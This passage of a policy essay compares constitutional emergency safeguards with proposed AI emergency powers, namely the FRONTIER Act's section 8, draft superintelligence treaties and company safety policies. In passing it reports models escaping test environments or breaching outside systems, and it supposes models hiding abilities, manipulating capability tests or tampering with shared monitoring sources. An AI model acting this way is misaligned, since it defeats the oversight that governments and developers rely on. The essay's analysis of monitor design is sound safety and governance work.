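- "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground, alongside war and external aggression.
- The president can act only on a written decision of the whole cabinet.
- Both houses must approve within a month, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members, and again every six months.
- A simple majority of the lower house can end the emergency, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting to consider this.
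- No emergency can suspend the right to life and personal liberty or the protections against unfair criminal punishment.

The two-thirds rule would probably not have stopped Gandhi, whose party had won 352 of 518 seats in 1971, or 68 percent. Requiring an armed rebellion would have been more useful, because nobody could have mistaken a court judgment and a protest movement for one. The cabinet rule would have forced her to persuade her ministers before the arrests. India has not declared a national emergency since, despite insurgencies and a border conflict in Kashmir. The memory of 1975 may have restrained later governments as much as the new text did.

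### Do expiry dates force a real review?

The effect of an expiry date depends first on who can renew. American presidents and the South African minister renewed by notice, without having to persuade anyone. Under Ackerman's rules, a president would have to ask for a vote to extend an emergency.

Votes to renew emergency powers can become routine too. When Ackerman wrote, Israel had been under a state of emergency since its founding, and its parliament could renew it every year by a simple majority. Britain's parliament passed a temporary anti-terrorism law in 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2000.

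The American Patriot Act of 2001 produced more varied results. Congress put a four-year limit on some of the act's surveillance powers. When they came up for renewal, it made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent and kept extending the other two. In 2015 it let those two lapse briefly, then restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2020 it let them lapse altogether. The 2015 reform came about partly because of the deadline and partly because Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had revealed the phone programme two years earlier, so legislators knew what they were renewing.

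These histories are few, and none compares similar powers with and without an end date, but they suggest that a deadline leads to a real review when legislators know how the powers are being used and the government could lose the vote. That is a reason to combine expiry dates with opposition control of oversight, as Ackerman proposed.

Drafters also have to decide whether legislators vote on all the emergency powers together or on each one separately. The legal scholar David Cole argued that different powers need different time limits. Ackerman preferred a single vote on the whole package, so that voters would know whom to blame. But a legislator who wanted to keep a quarantine would then also have to vote to keep detention without evidence.

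Canada instead sets a time limit for each type of emergency, with 30 days for threats to public order, 60 for international emergencies, 90 for natural disasters and 120 for war. The government first used the law on 14 February 2022, against truckers and other protesters blockading Ottawa and several border crossings. It revoked the emergency nine days later, while the Senate was still debating it. The police had largely cleared the streets by then, so the coming Senate vote may not have been the deciding reason. The law then required a public inquiry.

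### Design rules in order of value

This order is a judgment, based on how much each rule would have changed in the cases and how much speed it costs.

1. An emergency should end within days unless a majority of all legislators vote to continue it. Yoon would almost certainly have lost such a vote in South Korea's opposition-led Assembly. The government loses no time in the first days, though a needed emergency could later lapse by accident.
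2. Nobody should be able to dissolve the legislature or stop it from meeting, and a standby committee should replace it if it cannot meet. Hindenburg saved his decrees in 1930 by dissolving the Reichstag, and Marcos never let Congress return. This rule does not slow the executive at all.
3. The constitution, the election rules and the courts should stay as they are until the emergency is over, and emergency orders should lapse with it. Turkey's referendum of 2017 is the clearest warning. Permanent reforms have to wait, which rarely matters in a crisis.
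4. Other laws should not offer similar powers on easier terms. South Africa's Covid restrictions never had to pass the votes in section 37. Closing such routes could slow the response to floods and epidemics, so short and local measures need an exception.
5. Each renewal should need a larger share of all members. This would probably have ended Turkey's emergency before the referendum. It costs nothing for the first two months, but afterwards it gives a minority the power to end a necessary emergency, and it does nothing against a bloc like Bukele's.
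6. Opposition members should run the oversight committees and see the documents. In Mindanao, neither Congress nor the Supreme Court seriously tested the president's facts. Officials would spend time answering questions, and some secrets might leak.
7. Courts should have to rule on a declaration by a fixed date, with a consequence if they miss it. The Philippine Supreme Court's late ruling on Maguindanao shows why a deadline alone is not enough. Review can distract security services in the first weeks, so the deadline should not be too short.
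8. The trigger should be an event that has already happened and that others can verify. Gandhi's "internal disturbance" shows what a vague trigger allows. This rule costs the most speed, because a government may have to wait for harm it can see coming. It also ranks last because Yoon ignored his trigger and Orbán's majority added a new one.

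## The United States, 2026: emergency powers over AI models

South Africa's government avoided the votes its emergency clause requires by relying on a looser statute. The United States had no emergency law for AI models in June 2026, so officials restricted two models under export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Six weeks later, members of Congress proposed a power specifically for restricting AI models.

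### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. Fable 5 was a limited version of a more capable model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered to only a few customers because it feared misuse in cyberattacks. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Trump administration directed the company to prevent foreign nationals from using either model, and by that night Anthropic had taken both offline.

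The directive concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. It probably had little choice, because a service open to the public cannot easily check each user's nationality. A restriction on some users can therefore end access for all of them.

In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented". Export controls do not require the president to declare an emergency. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is permanent law, and it counts some transfers of technology to foreigners inside the United States as exports. It also exempts decisions made under it from the general statute companies use to challenge federal agencies in court.

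According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the government's national security concerns, and called the matter a "misunderstanding". It accepted the power but objected to the procedure, saying that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Commerce Department did not immediately comment. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government vetting before release.

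There is a reasonable case for acting that fast. Anthropic had judged Mythos too risky for general use, and Fable was closely related to it. If officials had learned that a foreign government was exploiting either model, a public explanation might have revealed how they knew. But this doesn't justify keeping the reasons from Anthropic, which could hardly fix a problem without knowing what it was. Officials could have briefed employees with security clearances. Access later returned, but a future administration could use the same route.

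### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Its lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan's office supported the bill by citing a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems.

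Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the bill deals with safety plans, audits and incident reports. The July text was revised in November, so some of its details may no longer hold.

An order could cover a model's development, its release to customers or its use inside the company. Internal use matters because a developer's strongest model may be unreleased. The Secretary could also limit the order to certain users or purposes, or apply it only while a particular safeguard is missing. With this power in June, the Secretary could have banned specific uses of Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed the problems with them, instead of banning users by nationality.

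### A number attached to a prediction

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get from public sources.
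- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Despite its figures, this is a judged trigger rather than a measured one, because the Secretary has to predict deaths that have not happened. The definition also specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, requiring only that its probability be "foreseeable and material". Suppose one model has an even chance of enabling a $2 billion theft this year, and another has a 1 in 5,000 chance of helping someone start a deadly epidemic in the next decade. The definition would allow the Secretary to restrict both models or only the first.

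The word "imminent" also restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. A small chance of an epidemic in ten years is arguably a present risk. Judges might read "imminent" more strictly, since it would otherwise add almost nothing, but not until the first order had been in force for some time.

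Elsewhere the bill lists events that outsiders could check much more easily. A "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), a loss of control over the model, and deception by the model to evade its developer's monitoring. The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours, but the Secretary can issue an order without one. The bill could have required an incident at least for orders issued without warning, since there is usually time to call the company first when the only evidence of danger is a test result.

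### The first 45 days

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Normally the Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Secretary can skip this if there is no time, but must explain why in writing and serve the explanation with the order.

Every order must describe what creates the risk, what the company has to stop doing, and what would end the restriction. If the company could remove the danger itself, the order must also describe how. These requirements address most of Anthropic's complaint about June, and they barely slow the government down, since an official who knows why a model is dangerous can write down the reason in an hour.

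The table shows the longest timetable the July text allows before a renewal, assuming the company asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Four congressional committees must have a copy by now |
| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the company's challenge |
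| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

At the hearing, the company can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary also makes the decision and may choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Kelsen's objection that nobody should judge his own case applies here too.

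The hearing deadline is unusually strong. The Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the company's challenge, so if the Secretary stalls, the provisional order expires on day 45. The Philippine Supreme Court faced no such penalty when it ruled late on Maguindanao. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different, a rule that would have prevented Brüning from reissuing his budget decree in July 1930.

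No judge could review or suspend a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company that accepted that the law was constitutional but believed the Secretary was punishing it for its politics might not fit that exception. It could spend 45 days offline before any judge heard its complaint. Defying the order in the meantime would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

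### Final orders and their renewal

For a final order, the Secretary must make a full written finding that includes its factual basis. The finding must include a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, and section 8 does not require it to publish any. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), so in effect one person decides.

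A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding based on current facts. Congress receives the documents but does not vote. These rules require more of the Secretary than the National Emergencies Act requires of a president, but the person who holds the power still decides whether to renew the order.

The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for ruling, and the order normally stays in force while the court considers the case. The court can overturn the order only if the Secretary acted unlawfully, arbitrarily or in abuse of discretion, which is a deferential test. A ruling could easily take longer than 90 days, although each renewal gives the company a new order to challenge.

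If an official misses a renewal by a day, the restriction ends and cannot return until the facts change, even if everyone agrees that the model is dangerous. This is because a new final order requires a provisional order already in force, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. A short extra order, approved by a judge, would cover accidents without letting the Secretary start again at will.

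### Could the government still use export controls?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. No other American emergency law discussed so far rules out alternatives so firmly.

But the rule depends on the government's grounds for acting. If officials restrict a model to keep it from foreign spies, or to protect an American lead in technology, they are not relying on a catastrophic risk, and section 8 doesn't apply. The June directive did not specify any concern. A company under such a directive would have to prove the government's real reason before it could use the rule, and the government would have an incentive to say as little as possible.

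Drafters could make the rule depend on what an order does. For example, the rule could require any federal order that in practice takes a frontier model away from the American public to follow section 8, whatever the order's stated purpose. It would not cover ordinary limits on sales to hostile countries. The government would lose some flexibility over models that pose less than catastrophic security threats, but it could ask Congress for a separate power with its own limits.

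### How section 8 compares with the design rules

| Design rule | Section 8 in the July text |
| --- | --- |
| The emergency ends within days unless the legislature votes to continue it | The first order ends within 45 days, but the Secretary can continue the restriction without a vote |
| Nobody can stop the checking body from working | Congress is unaffected, but courts have to wait for a final order |
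| Permanent rules stay as they are | Orders change no statute, and all of them lapse |
| Other laws offer no easier route | True only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk |
| Each renewal needs a larger majority | No majority at any stage |
| The opposition runs oversight | Committees get the documents, but the majority party in each chamber controls its committees |
| Courts rule by a fixed date, with a consequence for missing it | The Secretary's hearing has both, but the court has neither |
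| The trigger is an event that others can verify | The trigger is a prediction |

Some of these rules suit a national emergency better than they suit an order against one company. Congress would be poorly placed to decide whether a particular model can help build a weapon, and rival developers would lobby its members. The lack of congressional votes is therefore a less serious defect than the lack of review by a judge.

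American law already has a procedure that would help. In foreign intelligence emergencies, the attorney general can start surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. The judges who hear these applications are used to secret evidence. If the Secretary of Commerce had to follow the same procedure, a dangerous model could still go offline within the hour, but the company would wait about a week for an independent decision instead of up to 45 days.

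### Other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal from 2026, includes a 48-hour request for reconsideration. This protects a developer less if the agency that shut down the model also answers the request, since it is unlikely to reverse its decision within two days. Aviation law uses the same period more effectively because a different agency answers. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's licence by emergency order, the pilot has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days.

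The Kill Switch Act also excludes testing. Such an exclusion makes sense for bad behaviour that evaluators deliberately provoke, because otherwise careful developers would risk a shutdown when they look for problems. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar exception in its definition of deception. But an exclusion that covers everything that happens during a test would also cover a model's escape from the test.

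The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Politico had published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

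Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. The order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Evidence is the harder problem, because a government that suspects a model is dangerous may need the developer's cooperation to prove it, and the developer would have strong reason to delay. Anthropic's draft deserves close examination because the company would be subject to such a law, though the June directive did give it a real grievance.

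The SAFE AI Act has appeared as an outline, and California's recommendations of November 2026 are not binding. States may still have room to act if the FRONTIER Act passes. Section 9 of that act would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A state power to suspend a dangerous model doesn't obviously fall under any of these, though a developer would probably argue that it conflicts with the federal power.

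The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then dies and has to be reintroduced.

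### Too weak to stop a disaster

People who worry most about AI catastrophes have good reasons to find section 8 too weak. The Secretary may issue an order but doesn't have to, and the Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business. If the Secretary refused to act on a catastrophic risk, the exclusivity rule would stop other departments from stepping in, and the president's remedy would be to replace the Secretary.

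The government might also not find out about a danger in time. Only the outside verifiers of the largest developers (probably about five companies) would have to alert the Secretary. The bill gives officials no power to demand documents or question employees, so they would depend mostly on what companies chose to report.

The power would not cover some dangerous models. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. An order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded a model's published weights could keep running it. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Secretary could not use section 8 to stop a danger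 from the government's own lawful use of a model.

### Strong enough to ruin a company

The opposite worry is that a Secretary could use the same section against a company the administration disliked. A month and a half offline would send many customers to competitors, and some would not return even if the company won its case. The threat of an order alone might make a developer drop a lawsuit or change a policy.

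The July text would make this easier than it needs to be. The Secretary must publish final orders and renewals but not provisional orders, so the public might never learn why a model disappeared for six weeks unless the company or a member of Congress disclosed the reason. The text also doesn't require the Secretary to treat similar models alike. If three developers have models that are about equally good at finding security flaws, the Secretary can suspend only one.

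Many changes that would reassure one side would alarm the other. A higher standard of proof protects companies but slows the response to a real danger, while a broader trigger speeds the response but leaves companies less protected. Both sides could still agree on some changes. Requiring a judge to rule within a week would not slow the government's response on the first day. The law could also require the Secretary to explain, in every finding, why the order does not cover competing models with similar abilities. An honest Secretary would either have an answer ready or realise that the order should cover those models too.

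## Crisis clauses for an international AI settlement: triggers that can be checked and automatic expiry

An order under the FRONTIER Act can only restrict a model, but an international settlement that banned some kinds of AI development could also contain a clause that lifts the ban during a crisis.

### Tightening and loosening

A tightening clause lets someone impose stricter limits in an emergency, for example by halting a training run. A loosening clause lets someone relax the limits, which a government might want if it needed a stronger model to defend its networks, or if a state outside the agreement seemed close to building something dangerous.

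A state that gained control of a tightening clause could use a vague warning to shut down foreign data centres while keeping its own running, and end the crisis with a lead. It could also seize chips for safekeeping and never return them. A state that regrets having signed could declare an emergency under a loosening clause and lawfully resume the development it had promised to stop.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a false alarm shuts a data centre for a week, a week's work is lost, but a model trained during a mistaken suspension of the rules still exists when the suspension ends. This suggests that it should be quick and easy to tighten restrictions for a few days, and slow and difficult to loosen them. That is an inference from the national cases, and the one clear exception is bombing a data centre, which tightens restrictions but can't be undone.

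### Two draft treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A Director-General would run a technical body under the Council.

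If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may immediately change the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

This is close to a good design for tightening the thresholds, because the Director-General can act alone within minutes and the change ends after 30 days unless Washington and Beijing both want to keep it. But the wording covers any change, so the Director-General could also raise the thresholds. Scher and colleagues think their agreement resists pressure to relax them because that requires consensus on the council. Under this wording, though, the Director-General could relax them alone for the first 30 days, unless a government used its general veto over the technical body sooner.

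By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. In those 30 days it could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 250 times the limit. Drafters could remove this risk by letting the Director-General make only stricter changes.

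*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for such a ban, has a companion treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty contains the same 30-day power but has a council of 15 members. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those present and voting can keep a change in force, so six votes can be enough. Letting a particular activity, such as medical research, exceed the limit takes a two-thirds vote. Raising the limit for everyone is therefore easier than making one exception, and a government without the votes for an exception could ask for a general increase instead.

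Neither draft stops the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31, much as Brüning reissued his budget decree in 1930.

The version for the two-member council has an easier way to loosen the training limit, which doesn't require an emergency. The technical body can exempt safety evaluations, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". Either government can veto an exemption, but exemptions have no end date.

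Both drafts also allow "protective actions". A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The acting state decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough, and other parties promise not to retaliate. In trade law, the threat of retaliation gives a government some reason not to invent a security problem, and these drafts remove that threat.

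Scher and colleagues do require the action to be proportionate and normally a last resort. The state must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory. The Executive Council then reviews the action, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The 15-member council avoids this problem by deciding such cases by majority.

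A state may withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable its large chip clusters. On paper, these requirements make withdrawal a poor way to resume development. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

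### Powers prepared in advance

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect serious international rules only after an AI disaster. Their report for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, urges governments to prepare now. It recommends national crisis powers that start automatically under "pre-defined 'trigger' conditions". Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and alert other countries, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. The recommendation gives no figures for the triggers and no end date for the powers.

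They also want draft treaties ready to sign. Diplomats had prepared a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of potent greenhouse gases, years before countries agreed to it in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

Wilkinson and colleagues see crises as an opportunity because they "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes". Emergencies did the same for Marcos and Hitler. That supports negotiating the text in calm times, as Wilkinson and colleagues propose, but it also means the text should already contain its own limits, because few people will insist on adding them during a disaster.

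In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose capability thresholds as triggers under Chinese domestic law. Chinese emergency law divides a crisis into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to specific safeguards for each capability level. If an emergency began anyway, they could suspend access to the model, and computing providers could cut off its hardware.

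Zhang and colleagues focus on preventing emergencies, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They pay less attention to how emergency restrictions would end. They want binding rules because voluntary ones have a weak record. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so.

### Company promises that depend on competitors

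Some AI companies already have loosening clauses in their own safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced one that applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but only if it:

- confirms that the risks have really changed
- announces the adjustment publicly
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
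- keeps its safeguards at a more protective level

The duty to announce the change resembles the notice a state must give when it derogates from a human rights treaty. But none of the four conditions sets an end date, and OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic's original policy had a firmer trigger. The company would stop training if its models reached a certain level and it could not be sure they were safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any safeguards already in place.

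The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such a model have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

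The reasoning is respectable, because if the most careful company stops alone, the least careful one sets the pace. But the condition depends on facts about rivals that a company often cannot verify, as Anthropic admits, and competition gives the company a reason to believe the worst. If several companies adopt similar clauses, one careless release, or even a rumour of one, could lead each of them in turn to relax its safeguards. A settlement could reduce this risk by letting an outside body confirm the release and restoring the old safeguards after a fixed period.

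A company can also rewrite its rules when they begin to constrain it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, after tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next model. It had first set out its thresholds in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on hold. The trigger worked quickly, but OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contained it. The company said the changes tightened its standards, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company had to approve them.

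### Four possible triggers

A treaty could attach its crisis powers to several kinds of evidence:

| Trigger | Who can check it | How soon | How to game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute above a limit | Inspectors at declared sites | Before or during the run | Split the run among small clusters, or find more efficient methods |
| Chips in undeclared places | Inspectors, satellites, intelligence agencies | Days or weeks for large sites | Spread the chips among many small sites |
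| A dangerous result in a capability test | The developer, or an agency with access to the model | During or after training | Choose easy tests, or train a model to hide its abilities |
| Recorded harm | Victims, police, other governments | After the harm, often within days | Conceal it, blame someone else, or cause it deliberately |

Training compute is the easiest trigger to quantify, but a fixed limit goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed just below the limit could, after three years, match a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the treaty began. Progress can also come in jumps. One invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold saving, according to the same research. Even if no government ever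 abused it, an AI settlement would need a lawful way to tighten its compute limit.

Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. A location trigger would therefore catch a large secret project much more reliably than a small one. More efficient training methods would make small projects more dangerous.

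Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to use them. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the model already exists by the time a test detects the danger. Test results also need interpretation, as OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" shows. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026 and called it "difficult to operationalize". It also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

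A trigger based on recorded harm is the hardest to dismiss, but it comes too late to prevent the first disaster. Under existing reporting rules, reports would arrive fairly quickly. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours in New York from January 2027, and two to five days for serious incidents under a voluntary European code.

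Finding out who or what caused the harm can take far longer. Wilkinson and colleagues partly blame disputes over attribution for the world's poor response to Covid-19. A harm trigger also rewards a government that provokes an incident, as prosecutors accused Yoon of doing.

### One detector or two

When emergencies are rare, fewer than half of a trigger's alarms may be real, even if it seems quite accurate. Suppose one real emergency occurs in 120 months, and a detector has a 90 percent chance of catching it but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet months. On average, it would raise 0.9 true alarms and 119 × 0.01, or about 1.2, false ones.

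A second, independent detector with the same error rates gives drafters a choice. They can act when either one raises an alarm, or only when both do:

| Rule | Chance of catching the emergency | False alarms in 120 months | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | 90% | 1.2 | 43% |
| Either of two | 99% | 2.4 | 29% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring both nearly eliminates false alarms, because the chance that both go off in a month with no emergency is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But it also raises the share of emergencies missed from 10 percent to 19 percent.

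The two kinds of clause seem to need different rules. An alarm from either detector should be enough to trigger a short pause in training, since missing only 1 percent of emergencies is worth two or three wasted weeks in a decade. Both detectors should have to agree before the limits are loosened, because a false alarm might lead to a dangerous model, whereas if the detectors miss a real emergency, the ordinary limits still apply.

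The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent. If both use power readings from the same meter, a fault in that meter can set off both. Suppose half of each detector's false alarms come from such a shared source. Then both give a false alarm together in about 0.5 percent of quiet months, which is about 0.6 false alarms over the whole period instead of 0.01. The second detector still looks like a safeguard, but joint false alarms are about fifty times as frequent as they would be if the detectors were independent. If the detectors share all their sources of error, the second adds no protection against false alarms.

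In the Philippines in 2017, Congress and the Supreme Court likewise both relied on Duterte's account of the facts. A hostile state would also look for any source the monitors share, and an AI system might too, because tampering with it could set off both alarms or silence them. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitors should therefore not depend on software that the monitored system can reach. One monitor could read the chips directly while another, with different staff and suppliers, measured the building's electricity use from outside.

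Nobody has measured error rates like these for AI emergencies, and the actual rates could be much higher. Powers that start automatically, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, should therefore begin with steps that officials can easily reverse.

### What expiry cannot undo

Drafters cannot rely on an expiry date as much when suspending a limit on AI training as they can with curfews or tariffs. After an ordinary emergency, soldiers can return to barracks and suspended rights can come back into force. An expiry date in an AI settlement lets operators know when their permission ends and restores the limit on new training, but it does not erase a model already trained or what its developers learned.

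An AI settlement could forbid irreversible acts even in an emergency. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's test, a rule cannot be suspended if suspending it could never become necessary. A ban on publishing a new model's weights probably meets that test. It is hard to think of a crisis that would require giving everyone a permanent copy, since officials could share access with the people who need it.

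New training is a harder case, since a stronger model might help against an attack. But a training run large enough to make a major difference usually takes weeks, so a council that spends three days deciding adds little delay. In the meantime, the government can use existing models, give them more chips or borrow an ally's. The strongest case for urgent training is a small modification to an existing defensive model, but governments could prepare many of those before a crisis.

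If the parties allow a new model, they could keep its weights encrypted at a monitored site, with three governments each holding part of the key so that none could run the model alone. This works only if it begins when training does, because anyone who copied the weights before they were encrypted would have the whole model and would not need the key.

Deletion has the same limit, because inspectors can't certify that nobody kept another copy of a file. They can certify that a chip is gone by watching it being crushed, as the draft treaties require for decommissioned chips. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above their proposed limit by mid-2025. Many had published weights, and the drafters accept that they could not stop people from using these models. Deletion is still worth requiring, because a government caught using the model later would have no innocent explanation.

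Governments may also not want to delete a model that has just stopped a cyberattack or helped design a vaccine. Deletion should therefore be the default, so that those who want to keep the model have to win a vote.

### A model clause

The proposal below is inferred from the national cases and the draft treaties, and no government or organisation has put it forward. It assumes a council of 15 states that includes the United States and China, and two independent monitoring bodies.

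1. If either monitoring body detects an event on the agreed list, the Director-General may pause training for up to seven days at the site concerned and at every site that meets the same measured description.
2. A majority of all council members may renew the pause for 30 days at a time. The state whose site caused the alarm has no vote. The Director-General may not order a second pause on the same facts.
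3. Nobody may exceed the training limit in a crisis unless both monitoring bodies confirm a listed event, 12 council members agree, including the United States and China, and a review panel approves. The permission must name the site, the purpose, the maximum computing and an end date within 30 days.
4. Nobody acting under this clause may publish or export model weights, connect a new model to outside networks, seize or destroy chips, or amend the agreement.
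5. Three states hold the keys to any model trained under paragraph 3. Inspectors delete every known copy on the end date unless all council members agree to keep one sealed.
6. Whoever orders or requests a measure must give all parties written reasons within 24 hours.
7. Nobody may use another part of the agreement to get the same result on easier terms.

Some parts have precedents, while others are guesses about what would work:

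| Part of the clause | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Quick action by one official, then a vote | The draft treaties, with a shorter first period |
| No second pause on the same facts | The FRONTIER Act |
| Written reasons and notice | Human rights treaties and the draft treaties |
| No easier route | South Africa's experience during Covid-19 |
| Either monitor for tightening, both for loosening | Inference from the invented example |
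| Equal treatment of similar sites | Inference from the risk that a state will target its rivals |
| Vetoes only over loosening | Inference from the difference in the harm each mistake can do |
| Shared keys and deletion by default | Inference from the limits of expiry |

In the two-member council, either government can block almost anything, including an inspection of its own sites. A veto over loosening the limit protects the settlement, because the limit stays in force when the governments disagree, but a state under suspicion can use a veto over tightening to protect itself.

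### Speed and secrecy

The Director-General could order a pause within minutes of an alarm. A large data centre could exceed the training limit in under three hours, so the monitors would have to report continuously rather than daily.

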